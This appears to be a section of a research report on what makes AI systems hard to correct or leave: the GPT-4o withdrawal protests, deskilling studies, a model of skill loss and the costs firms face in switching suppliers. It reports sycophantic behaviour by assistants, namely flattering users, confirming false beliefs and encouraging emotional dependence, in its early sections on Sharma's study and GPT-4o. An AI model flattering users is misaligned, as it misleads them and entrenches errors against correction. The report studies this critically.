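The analysis of Claude conversations by Sharma and colleagues gives some idea of what happens when users discover the harm. Users gave above-average ratings to conversations that could have distorted their beliefs, values or actions. The researchers also looked for signs that the distortion had happened. Ratings were well below average where users had sent messages or made value judgements that did not reflect their own values, and in many of these conversations the users expressed regret. But ratings stayed above average where users had adopted false beliefs, and most of those users went on believing what the assistant had confirmed.

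People seem to stop approving of a system once they notice that it has harmed them, which is encouraging. But researchers and developers can recognise an error that many users have not noticed, and those users may oppose a correction in good faith because the system seems to them to be working well.

Ratings affect the model only through training, so Sharma and colleagues tested how a reward model handles such cases. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite harmful deference, such as a user asking to be told what to do, generated 32 responses to each, and had a standard Anthropic reward model choose among them. Choosing from more responses did not substantially change the share that encouraged deference. The reward model, which Anthropic had trained to favour honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, did not reproduce the bias in users' raw ratings, but it did not correct the behaviour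 either. The prompts were artificial, so the result gives little indication of how often the problem arises in normal use.

In the same study, Sharma and colleagues found some evidence of habit in 3,850 conversations showing moderate or severe reliance on the assistant. Some users asked it whether to shower or eat first, worried about reaching their message limit, or kept returning after saying they meant to act independently. About a quarter had no working support from other people. Ishtiaque Ahmed, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, told KIOS's *AI's a suck up* (2026) that flattering assistants and social media both create "addictive, personalized feedback loops".

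The conversation records cannot confirm that comparison. Sharma and colleagues studied each conversation separately, so they could not tell whether using Claude had made people dependent or whether people had turned to Claude because they had no one else. Signs of reliance and other risk factors did become more common in user-rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but the people giving ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss their problems.

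### The withdrawal, return and retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and made it the default model in ChatGPT. It remained the default for 451 days, longer than any other model since the original ChatGPT (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). In April 2025, OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o because it was too flattering. The model had this problem before the update too, as Cheng and colleagues found when they tested a version from November 2024.

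On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default and removed the older model for most users. Users began protesting within hours, many under the hashtag #keep4o. Within days, chief executive Sam Altman acknowledged the complaints and OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option for paying users. The company later said that some subscribers needed more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style.

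OpenAI regarded some of that attachment as a problem. Later in August, it said that GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o included reducing "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance". It also did not fully restore access to GPT-4o. In late September, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system could switch to another model during sensitive or emotional conversations, even if the user had selected GPT-4o.

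On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that newer models had gained the personality and customisation features users had asked for. The protest grew again, and posting under the hashtag peaked around the retirement date, but this time OpenAI did not bring the model back.

Press estimates of how many people were still using GPT-4o range from about 100,000 to about 800,000. They differ because OpenAI said that 0.1% of users chose it each day but didn't give the total number of users. Sharma and colleagues cite a figure of more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users, and 0.1% of 800 million is 800,000. An estimate of 100,000 assumes a total of only 100 million. Since OpenAI's percentage describes daily choices, the right total is the number of daily users, which is smaller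 than the weekly number. The higher estimate is therefore probably too high for a single day, although more people may have used GPT-4o occasionally.

If OpenAI counted everyone who used ChatGPT, the percentage also understates how popular GPT-4o was among people who could choose it, because most users were not paying and did not have the option. If one user in twenty had access, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with a choice. That would still be a small minority, but the percentage cannot show how many others would have chosen GPT-4o if it had been free or the default.

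OpenAI's January notice announced no immediate change to its API, which developers use to build its models into their own software. On 17 February, however, the company removed the API version that was updated to match the GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Its developer pages still listed a fixed version from November 2024 when Wu checked them in August 2026. Someone with the necessary skills could therefore still use a form of GPT-4o outside ChatGPT, but not the latest version that ChatGPT users had known.

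### Who protested and why

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examines the first protest. Lai collected 1,482 English-language X posts containing the hashtag between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers read every post and recorded which of ten themes it contained. About 13% expressed what Lai calls instrumental dependence, meaning that the writer had built GPT-4o into their work. About 27% expressed relational attachment, meaning that the writer treated the model as a companion, and 6% expressed both. Most posts contained none of the ten themes.

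Lai's distinction helps explain why switching models was harder for some users than for others. People who depended on the model for work had learned its quirks and written prompts that suited it, and they could do the same for another model given time. People who thought of the model as a particular companion could not replace it this way, even if a competitor offered something similar. One user who had named the assistant Rui wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

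Some of the anger was about how OpenAI had made the change. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to contain demands for rights or a say in the decision (28% versus 15%). Among the 31 posts with the strongest language, such as "forced" or "imposed", about half contained such demands. That is too few posts to establish much, but the pattern suggests that a developer might reduce resistance by giving people notice and a choice. However, OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice of the February retirement, and the protest still grew.

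Wu followed the movement for longer, collecting 61,846 original posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Wu defined the categories and used GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, to sort the posts. About 22,900 posts gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing changes to it. A post could count towards two categories, so the percentages below add up to more than 100.

| Reason | Share of posts giving a reason |
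|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| Conversational style or quality of responses | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No adequate replacement | 28% |
| Wider social or ethical concerns | 25% |
| Personal help or a history of working together | 11% |

Users demanded more than the return of GPT-4o. In 46% of the about 27,600 posts that made a demand, they wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility. In 42%, they asked it to restore or keep GPT-4o. In 21%, they wanted it to stop or reverse changes to how the model behaved, including safety mechanisms and the switching of emotional conversations to other models. These last users objected to changes in a system they could still use, which shows that repairing a system in place can also provoke resistance.

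Wu's results are provisional. In a check of 200 posts, five AI models and one person agreed fairly well on the main reasons, but Wu had not yet completed similar checks for the demands. The posts also end on 31 March 2026, when activity was falling but had not stopped, so they cannot show how much of the campaign continued into late 2026.

A more basic limitation is that both studies sampled a protest. People who preferred GPT-5, changed models without difficulty or never noticed the change had little reason to use the hashtag. The percentages therefore describe protesters and don't measure how common their views were among GPT-4o's users. Very active accounts also had a large influence. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts, and the accounts in Wu's study posted almost ten times each on average. People may also have written more dramatically in public than they would have in a private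 survey.

### Whether the loss was real

The protesters argued that they had lost something valuable and that OpenAI had not replaced it. One user, who ran a creative business, called GPT-4o a partner and said that losing it without notice had seriously harmed the business. Others found GPT-5 less creative or less able to follow nuance. Some said that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety or depression. Better test scores did not matter to these users, one of whom said, "I don't care if your new model is smarter."

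Wu generalizes this argument. A new model may perform better on average and still be worse for people whose way of working depended on the old one. A developer that looks only at average performance will miss their losses. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a comparison of psychological safety across GPT models, interprets the protest as grief caused by attachment rather than a rational judgement about lost abilities. But someone can grieve for a model and also be right that its replacement is worse for their work, and some posts in Lai's sample expressed both kinds of loss.

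Users' reports that the model was good for them are harder to interpret. People in the experiments trusted flattering advice and thought it objective, and Claude users who had adopted false beliefs often remained satisfied. A user's sincere report of benefit is therefore weak evidence that the model was not misleading them, though it is much better evidence that withdrawing the model caused distress and disruption. Even a justified correction can have these effects, and any estimate of the harm from correction should include them.

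The protest also doesn't show that people missed the flattery, because GPT-4o was warm, familiar and, for many of them, good at creative work. Neither Lai nor Wu could separate these qualities from its tendency to agree. Cheng and colleagues separated tone from agreement in their first experiment by writing friendly and machine-like versions of each response. Friendliness had no effect on how right participants thought they were, whereas agreement had a large effect. A developer might therefore be able to keep the warmth and remove much of the flattery. If users accepted such a model, their attachment would be much less of an obstacle to a careful correction than to a clumsy one. If they rejected it because it disagreed with them, that would be much stronger evidence that the flattery itself was keeping the system in place.

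### Why the protest succeeded only once

The August reversal is the clearest evidence that users can make a developer bring back a model with a known weakness. OpenAI could have kept GPT-4o switched off, but it restored the model because some customers wanted it, and GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT for another six months. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher who warned that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. This would be a case of entrenchment, because it could happen without the model having any aim of its own.

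Delay seems to have made it easier for OpenAI to retire GPT-4o in February, whereas in the timing model described earlier, delay makes correction harder because reliance keeps growing. New users started with GPT-5, existing users had time to move, and OpenAI added some of the qualities they had missed. In August, GPT-4o had been the default until the day before its removal, so OpenAI could not have known how many subscribers it might lose. By January it could see that few people were choosing GPT-4o. This mattered more than the amount of protest, since OpenAI retired the model even though there were more protest posts in February than in August.

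OpenAI had partly caused the low usage by making another model the default and requiring people to pay for the old one. A developer can therefore reduce reliance on a system gradually before removing it, which makes errors easier to correct. But because OpenAI's own choices lowered usage, the 0.1% figure does not measure how many users were satisfied with the replacement.

GPT-4o was otherwise easy to retire, because OpenAI alone controlled it, already had a successor running and did not need anyone else's permission. In nearly 1,000 of the posts Wu collected, protesters asked for long-term preservation or independent use, for example by having OpenAI publish the model's weights, the numerical values that would let anyone with suitable computers run it. If OpenAI had published them, it could still have removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, but it could not have withdrawn the model from people who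 had already copied it.

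## Lost skills and the ability to work without the system

People who lost GPT-4o could turn to another model. But an organisation that wants to stop using AI for a task altogether needs people who can do the task, and the longer it has relied on AI, the fewer of them it may have. Clarke listed this loss of skill among the ways a society could get stuck. It makes an AI system harder to abandon but has little effect on how hard the system is to fix while it stays in use.

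### How the cost of exit grows

Suppose a tax office hands the checking of returns to an AI system. Its inspectors get less practice, so they become slower and miss more errors. But they learned the work once, so a refresher course and a few months of practice would probably restore most of their lost skill.

New recruits are a bigger problem, because they never learn to check a return by hand. If careers last 40 years and the office recruits steadily, the share of staff who ever learned how falls to three quarters after ten years and half after twenty. Refresher courses cannot help people who never learned the skill, so the office would have to train them from the beginning, which takes as long as it always did.

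Once nobody needs the training, colleges stop offering it and the teachers retire. The office would then have to train new teachers before it could train inspectors. Suppose it needs 1,000 inspectors, training takes three years, and a teacher can take ten trainees at a time. With 100 teachers, the office would have its inspectors in three years, but with five it would need about nine, even if half of each class stayed on to teach.

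These numbers are invented, and no one has measured how far AI has moved any profession along this path. Fan (2026) argues in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that societies have recovered from past technological change by forming new skills. Records of AI use show what people do with skills they already have, but not whether newcomers are acquiring any. Experiments measure learning more directly, but only in small groups and particular settings. Fan concludes that existing data cannot settle whether AI is eroding skills across whole populations.

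### Experienced doctors

The best-known evidence that experienced people lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for growths. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* on four Polish centres that had introduced AI software to detect them. They compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a common precancerous growth, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards.

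*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of this kind. It cautions that the doctors may have seen different patients in the second period, or that detection may vary with the season. The study also could not measure recovery, because the doctors went on using the software for other patients.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on thirteen Norwegian doctors who performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers recorded how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

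| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the software was removed than before it was introduced. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors work unaided again. That would make it easier to stop using the software, but their trial did not measure unaided work during the AI phase, so it cannot show a loss followed by a recovery. The experienced doctors may also have lost little skill because the software had not improved their results and they may not have relied on it.

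The samples are too small to rule out a real decline. Within the statistical uncertainty, the experienced doctors' rate could have fallen from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large a drop as the Polish one. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which unaided detection did not decline after the software was introduced, though the doctors' growing experience over that time could have masked some loss of skill.

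### Students and programmers

Experiments on learners test whether newcomers acquire a skill in the first place. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) studied nearly 1,000 students in about fifty mathematics classes at a Turkish high school. During four 90-minute sessions, some students practised with a GPT-4 chatbot that would give them answers, others used a tutoring version that gave hints, and a control group had no AI.

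The students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than the control group but scored 17% lower on the test, which they took without AI. According to KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests*, students with the tutoring version, which gave hints, solved 127% more practice problems than the control group and did as well on the test. The hints therefore prevented the harm but did not make students better at mathematics. The results do not show whether the students who fell behind later caught up.

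Adults learning on the job showed a similar effect. In an Anthropic study, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library new to all of them. Half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. All then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic's summary, those who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The assistant did not make people significantly faster on average, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it.

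Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin grouped programmers by their approach. The groups that relied on it to write or fix their code, twelve programmers in all, averaged below 40%. Another twelve were in groups that asked it to explain concepts or the code it had written, and these groups averaged 65% or more, about as well as programmers without AI. But the programmers chose their own approach, so the more capable or curious ones may have asked better questions. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so the experiment could not show whether the low scorers would have learned Trio quickly once they had to work alone.

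*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people in total. Some participants worked through fraction or reading problems with GPT-5 available, while others had no AI. The first group then lost access without warning, and everyone faced three more problems unaided, any of which they could skip without penalty.

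| Experiment | Solved, after AI | Solved, no AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

In the first experiment, the researchers excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, but participants with AI could pass this check without understanding fractions. In a later experiment, they tested everyone beforehand instead. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. Participants who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as the control group.

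Ten minutes with a chatbot is very unlikely to have erased what people learned about fractions at school. The control group had just practised and the AI group mostly had not, so some of the gap must come from missed practice and some from being less willing to make an effort after getting instant answers. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately and do not know whether the effect would last for hours or days. But they cite a randomised trial by André Barcaui in which undergraduates who had used AI for coursework showed a lasting deficit.

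*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) covers a much longer period, the eleven quarters after ChatGPT appeared. It uses millions of interactions on a commercial mathematics platform and concludes that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on problems and the knowledge they gained. The study was observational, so it relies on differences in how easily students could use AI on particular problems and whether anyone was supervising them.

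The evidence that AI can stop people from learning skills is stronger than the evidence that it makes experts lose them. Failing to learn a skill is also the slower problem to reverse if people have to work without the system. None of these studies measured how long people take to regain a lost skill.

### The enrichment paradox model

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, tried to predict when such losses would become irreversible. In their model, H is human capability on a scale from 0 to 1, and D is the share of work that people delegate to AI. Capability changes at the rate

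α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD.

The first part represents learning, which comes only from the share of work people still do, 1 − D. People learn faster if they already have some skill, until they approach mastery. The small number ε, normally 0.01, lets people with no skill left start again through education or training. The second part represents forgetting, which increases with delegation. The constants α and β set the speeds of learning and forgetting.

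Delegation changes at the rate

D(1 − D)[γ(K − H) + δD],

where K is the capability of the AI system, γ measures how strongly people respond to its advantage over them, and δ measures social pressure. People therefore delegate more when the system is better than they are and when others are delegating too. This produces a vicious circle, because delegation lowers H, which makes the system look better still.

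Park and colleagues simulated 100 people over 200 time steps at different values of K. Capability stayed above 0.80 as long as K was below 0.80, but it ended at 0.59 when K was 0.85, 0.16 when K was 0.90 and 0.05 when K was 0.95. They place the point of steepest decline, K\*, at about 0.85. The "paradox" is that a better AI system leaves people much less capable.

The threshold depends on people's initial capability and how much work they delegate at first. The simulated people begin with a capability of about 0.8 and delegate a tenth of their work, so a system with K = 0.9 is better than most of them at the start. If they began at 0.95 and delegated only 2%, they would stay close to full capability at K = 0.9 under the same equations. Park and colleagues estimate K by dividing AI scores on professional and academic tests by expert human scores, which gives 0.86 for GPT-4 in March 2023 and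 0.96 for GPT-4.1 in April 2025. They treat these figures as upper bounds because doing well on a test is easier than doing a job.

The paper also claims that capability recovers far more slowly than it is lost, so that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover. The model's own baseline values, α = 0.05 and β = 0.03, do not support this. Under complete delegation, capability falls from 0.8 to 0.16 in about 54 steps. If people then stop using AI, the learning equation gives a return to 0.8 in about 59 steps. Even from zero, capability would reach 0.5 in about 92 steps. The paper gives a recovery time of 77.8 steps in one passage and about 2,000 in another, and the larger figure seems to ignore that learning speeds up as skill returns.

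In the model, people remain dependent mainly because they keep delegating to a system that is better than they are. An organisation that has decided to exit has already stopped delegating, but it still has to get through the 59 steps with staff who cannot yet do the work well. Whether it can manage this depends on how long a step is, which the model leaves undefined. Park and colleagues estimated forgetting rates of 0.047 per session for the Turkish students, 0.02 per week for the Polish doctors and 0.002 per month for airline pilots, then ran the simulations with a general value of 0.03 per step.

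Each of those rates comes from a single observed decline, so the equation was bound to fit. For the student rate, Park and colleagues also treat a failure to learn as forgetting. They support their account of recovery by writing that students who used the tutoring chatbot "recovered fully", but those students had matched the control group on the test and had nothing to recover from. The model fits mathematics scores from 15 countries well when internet adoption is used in place of delegation, but many other things changed in those countries between 2003 and 2022. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the data support only the rates of decline, and that the threshold and the slow recovery are still hypotheses.

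Their main policy result comes from simulations at K = 0.9 in which people must do a fixed share of their work without AI.

| Work done without AI | Final capability | Increase over no requirement |
|---|---|---|
| No requirement | 0.159 | |
| 10% | 0.218 | 37% |
| 20% | 0.305 | 92% |
| 30% | 0.418 | 163% |
| 40% | 0.528 | 232% |

In the simulation, one day a week without AI preserves 92% more capability than no requirement, but both amounts are small. Capability starts at about 0.8, so the weekly day prevents less than a quarter of the loss. Park and colleagues regard 0.5 as the minimum for resilience, and only the 40% requirement reaches it among the options they tested. The comparison also assumes that the AI system fails 5% of the time, which gives people some practice even without a requirement. No one has tested whether a day of unaided work preserves as much skill in a real workplace.

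### Skills that nobody needs back

Losing a skill usually does little harm. Few people miss being able to do long division quickly, and most people don't want back the many foraging skills that disappeared as farming spread. Park and colleagues agree that calculators are harmless, because arithmetic makes up only about 1% of people's mental work, but they assume that AI could take over 80% of that work by 2030.

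People can also use the time AI saves to learn something else. When Park and colleagues added a second skill to their model, total capability rose slightly if people put all the time they saved on one skill into the other. This worked only while AI was much better at the first skill than at the second. Once AI was good at both, people's skill in both declined.

When a supplier cannot repair a faulty system, it matters whether people could do the work without it. They would not have to do it the old way. A tax office, for example, might manage with simpler rules or fewer checks. Where people do need the old skill, surviving teachers and records make a large difference. In the model, raising ε from 0.01 to 0.25, which represents people retaining much more of what they once learned, cuts the recovery time from 77.8 steps to 28.

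In the late 1990s, when satellites had made navigating by the stars seem unnecessary, the US Naval Academy stopped requiring students to learn it. The academy began teaching it again in 2015 because satellite signals could fail or be attacked. Restoring the skill was fairly easy because almanacs, sextants and people who could teach it still existed. The episode shows that an institution can restore a course after nearly two decades, but it gives little idea of how hard it would be to run a fleet without satellite navigation, which the Navy kept.

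### Keeping exit possible

An organisation can reserve some work for people, or hold drills in which staff work as if the AI system had failed. A hospital could draw up one department's rota by hand each month, rotating the task so that everyone did it several times a year. The exercise would preserve some skill and show how long the work takes without AI, which the hospital would need to know before deciding whether to stop using the system. Supplier exit plans usually prepare an organisation to move to another system rather than to work without one.

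The US Federal Aviation Administration has recommended that pilots fly by hand more often when their workload is low, and armed forces train for operations with damaged or missing equipment. Park and colleagues cite both as precedents for practising without the system but present no evidence of how well they work. Airlines would need to choose carefully which skills pilots practise. Park and colleagues report that pilots kept their manual skills better than their awareness of the flight situation, although one of the studies they cite for this is titled *Flying the Needles: Flight Deck Automation Erodes Fine-Motor Flying Skills*.

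The Polish colonoscopy study gives some reason to doubt that unaided work is enough to preserve skill. After the software arrived, the 19 doctors still performed 648 procedures without it, or about 34 each in three months, and their detection rate fell anyway. If the software caused the fall, that substantial amount of unaided work did not prevent it. The doctors might have declined further without that work, and they were not treating it as training. Drills with measured results and feedback on what they had missed might do better, but this needs a trial.

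Drills for existing staff also don't help recruits who never learned the work. An organisation that wants to remain able to stop using the system for decades would have to train at least some newcomers without AI before giving them access to it, and keep enough teachers to expand the training if necessary. The findings on the tutoring chatbot and on programmers who asked for explanations suggest that learners can have some help from AI, provided they still have to solve the problems themselves.

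All of this costs money every year, and the organisation may never need it. Suppose reserved practice costs 2 a year and keeps the cost of exit at 50 instead of 150. It would save 100 on exit, so it is worth paying for if the chance of needing to leave is more than 2% a year. The organisation may think the chance is lower, especially if other people would suffer most of the harm from a faulty system. A rival that skips the practice would also save the 2 a year.

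## Firms, suppliers and the cost of changing systems

A firm that no longer trusts its AI system is more likely to look for another supplier than to go back to doing the work by hand. Changing supplier avoids the slow rebuilding of lost skills, but it has its own costs, most of which lie outside the model. Software can often call a different model after a small code change. But the firm has usually built much more around the old model, and must adapt or replace all of that too.

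### What a firm has to redo

Staff spend a lot of time adjusting prompts, the written instructions that tell a model how to behave, until one particular model responds well. Another model may respond differently to the same prompts, even if it comes from the same supplier. This matters more for agents, AI systems that use other software to carry out tasks in several steps. Forrester analyst Mike Gualtieri gave an example in IT Brew's *AI agents are making vendor switching messier*. After a change of model, a pricing agent might cut a price unexpectedly, and the firm could sell 10,000 items before anyone noticed.

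Some firms also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. They can take the examples to another supplier but usually not the resulting model. Michael Garland, a US government procurement lawyer, compares such a model to "a bucket of car parts that fits only one chassis". But a firm that fine-tunes an openly published model can copy the result to another host.

If the model answers questions from the firm's own documents, the firm also has a search index. The usual method converts each document into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and finds relevant documents by comparing these numbers. Numbers from different embedding models can't be compared with each other, so a firm that changes its embedding model has to process every document again. It can often avoid this by keeping the old embedding model and replacing only the model that writes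 the answers.

Tool connections let a model look up a customer or issue a refund, and agent workflows join many such steps. Both may need changes when a firm switches suppliers, because suppliers use different formats. The firm also has to rerun its evaluation tests, which are stored cases with criteria for an acceptable answer. Kimberly Bloomston, product chief at the software company 6sense, told IT Brew that a good set of tests makes changing models much less of "a leap of faith".

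A firm's tests can also preserve an error. If the firm based its criteria on answers that customers had rated highly, a more candid model might fail for disagreeing with those answers. The firm would then reject the correction because its tests had the same bias as the old model.

Many firms don't know how much they would have to change. Help Net Security's *Your enterprise AI footprint is about three times bigger than your model list* (2026) reports that the security company Snyk examined 3,044 business environments and found about three times as many AI components as the firms' lists of models suggested. Nearly half of the firms had no declared models in their code and used AI through other companies' services and software.

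An invented example shows how the costs add up. An insurer in the EU uses AI to answer customers' questions about their cover, and finds that the system too often agrees with customers who wrongly believe a loss is covered. A rival system charges the same and makes fewer of these mistakes. Changing to it would take the following work:

| Task | Hours |
|---|---|
| Rewrite 60 prompts, at 4 hours each | 240 |
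| Prepare examples and fine-tune the new model | 200 |
| Rebuild the search index | 120 |
| Adapt 15 tool connections, at 16 hours each | 240 |
| Rebuild 10 agent workflows, at 20 hours each | 200 |
| Run the evaluation tests and review the answers | 400 |
| Retrain 200 staff, at 3 hours each | 600 |
| **Total** | **2,000** |

At €80 an hour, the work costs €160,000. The insurer also keeps the old system running for two months in case the new one fails, at €20,000 a month, for a total of €200,000. If making fewer mistakes saves the insurer €10,000 a month, it recovers the cost in 20 months. But if customers bear most of the harm and the insurer saves only €3,000 a month, recovering the cost takes about five and a half years.

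### What firms report about changing supplier

Most of the available surveys come from companies, such as IBM, that sell products meant to reduce dependence on a supplier. In the IBM Institute for Business Value's *The calculus of AI sovereignty* (2026), 71% of 1,000 executives said it would be difficult to change their main AI supplier or model. Among those who had changed supplier or tried to in the past two years, 75% had found it difficult, for reasons that included moving data, checking the new model and meeting compliance requirements. "Difficult" could mean anything from a few unpleasant weeks to a failed project.

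Zapier, which sells software for connecting business applications, polled 500 US executives for *Nearly 3 in 4 enterprises say losing AI vendors would disrupt core business operations*. Of these executives, 89% thought they could change AI suppliers within four weeks. Two thirds had tried to move between AI platforms, and 58% of those who had tried said the attempt had failed or taken significantly more effort than expected.

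Zapier presents this as a contrast between confidence and experience, but the two results are compatible. If all 500 executives answered both questions, no more than 55 doubted that they could change within four weeks, while about 330 had tried to change. At least 275 of the 330, or 83%, must have remained confident. Many may have found the work harder than expected and still finished it within a month. Zapier also groups failed attempts with those that were only difficult, so its figures don't measure how often firms get stuck.

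Cloud computing may be harder to leave. Civo's *Lock-in is not theoretical* reports that only one in four UK leaders believed they could leave a major US cloud provider. Civo sells a competing cloud service, and the figure measures leaders' expectations rather than actual attempts to leave.

Market shares suggest that business customers are not completely locked in to their suppliers. State of AI's *AI Vendor Lock-In* reports that Anthropic has overtaken OpenAI in the business market, with a 40% share to OpenAI's 27%. The venture capital firm a16z, an investor in OpenAI, surveyed 100 large companies for *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* and concluded that the market was changing too quickly to have a lasting winner. But shares can change because firms choose a different supplier for new projects while keeping their existing systems. An error could persist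 in those older systems even as their supplier lost its lead.

### Scheduled retirements at OpenAI

Suppliers regularly force their customers to change models. On 22 April 2026, OpenAI announced that on 23 October it would shut down older models in its API, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, o1 and o4-mini. Every replacement suggested in *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of model retirements for developers, was a newer OpenAI model. Customers had six months to move, but some had to change more than the model's name.

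Firms with fine-tuned versions of these models had the most to redo, because several of those versions were closing too. According to an April reply on OpenAI's developer forum, *Deprecation of fine tuned models, but still can't access newer ones?* (2026), the suggested replacement for the small model GPT-4.1 nano was at first GPT-5 nano, which customers could not fine-tune. By August, OpenAI was instead recommending GPT-5.4 nano to replace the fine-tuned version. It has since scheduled GPT-5.4 nano to close on 1 April 2027, little more than five months after the October deadline.

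OpenAI is also withdrawing the fine-tuning service. From 6 January 2027, even active customers will not be able to start new fine-tuning jobs. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) points out that this leaves roughly ten weeks for retraining after the October closure. Firms that acted on the April notice had longer. After that, a firm that still needs a newly fine-tuned model will have to train it elsewhere or try to get similar results with prompts.

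Customers who used OpenAI's own tools have further work even if they stay with the company. OpenAI scheduled its services for storing prompts, running evaluation tests and building agents to close on 30 November 2026. The Assistants API, an older way of building assistants on its models, had closed that August after a year's notice.

These retirements make it hard to stay dependent on one particular model. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 is due to close after 16 months, before the insurer in the example would have recovered the cost of adopting it. In October, OpenAI gave three months' notice that the remaining fixed versions of GPT-4o in its API would close on 14 January 2027, although it promises at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires a faster change.

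If an error exists only in an old model, a supplier can remove it from thousands of businesses by retiring that model, whether or not they would have paid to switch on their own. Some customers may be able to keep using the old model by buying dedicated capacity, but most have to move.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Customers had no time to prepare when Anthropic disabled two models on 12 June 2026. The US government had ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. In a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), Anthropic said it could comply only by disabling both models for everyone. Its other models remained available.

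The government lifted the controls on 30 June and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). The suspension lasted 18 or 19 days, depending on which date marks its end. Customers who used the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer, according to McCann's *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (2026).

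The restored service included a new filter that blocked sensitive requests before they reached Fable 5. Anthropic warned that the filter might also block some legitimate programming work. The testing group BridgeMind reported that the model's debugging score had fallen from 86.2 to 25.9, and blamed the filter for passing too many tasks to an older Anthropic model. No one had independently verified these scores when IBTimes UK reported them in *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'*. Even so, a firm that had waited for Fable 5 to return would have needed to test it again.

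In IBM's survey, 81% of executives expected a seven-day outage at their main AI supplier to have a severe or critical effect. The suspension lasted more than twice as long, but it doesn't test that prediction because Anthropic's other models kept working, and customers could switch to them immediately. Customers also had little time to build anything around Fable 5, since Anthropic had published its safety documentation for the two models only three days before the order. A similar suspension after two years of use, or one covering every model from a supplier, could be far more disruptive.

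### Using AI to do the migration

AI may also make changing systems cheaper. OpenAI tells customers that Codex, its programming agent, can move their projects to a recommended replacement model. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (Schieferdecker, 2026) describes agents that can already plan, write, test and revise software, which is much of the work in a migration.

In the insurer's budget, the first five tasks take 1,000 hours. If agents cut this by 80%, the total would fall from 2,000 hours to 1,200. With two months of parallel running, the whole change would cost €136,000 and pay for itself in about 14 months. Testing and staff training would make up more than four fifths of the 1,200 hours. Agents could help with testing too, but someone would have to check that they were not approving the same mistakes. OpenAI still advises customers to run typical requests through both models and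 compare the results before switching.

Codex's migration feature moves a project to another OpenAI model, so it helps customers stay with OpenAI more than it helps them leave. A firm that wants to leave could still ask a programming agent to rewrite its software for a competitor's model.

Firms can also prepare by putting a gateway between their software and the models. The software sends every request in one format, and the gateway passes it to the model the firm has chosen. Sri Lanka Telecom's head of AI, Anil Pradeep Kumara, told IBM that his company had built one after frequent changes by cloud suppliers forced it to keep reworking its systems. Stacklok's *How to thrive in a multi-model world* (2026) recommends sending each task to the cheapest model that does it well enough, which only makes sense if changing models is easy. Stacklok has a commercial interest in this approach. A gateway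 handles the connection, but the firm may still need to rewrite its prompts and will still need to check the answers.

Schieferdecker argues that AI-based software production also creates new path dependencies. The more firms rely on AI to write and maintain their software, the more it matters who controls that AI. Because AI agents do the work, a firm might easily replace any one model but still be unable to maintain its software without agents of some kind.

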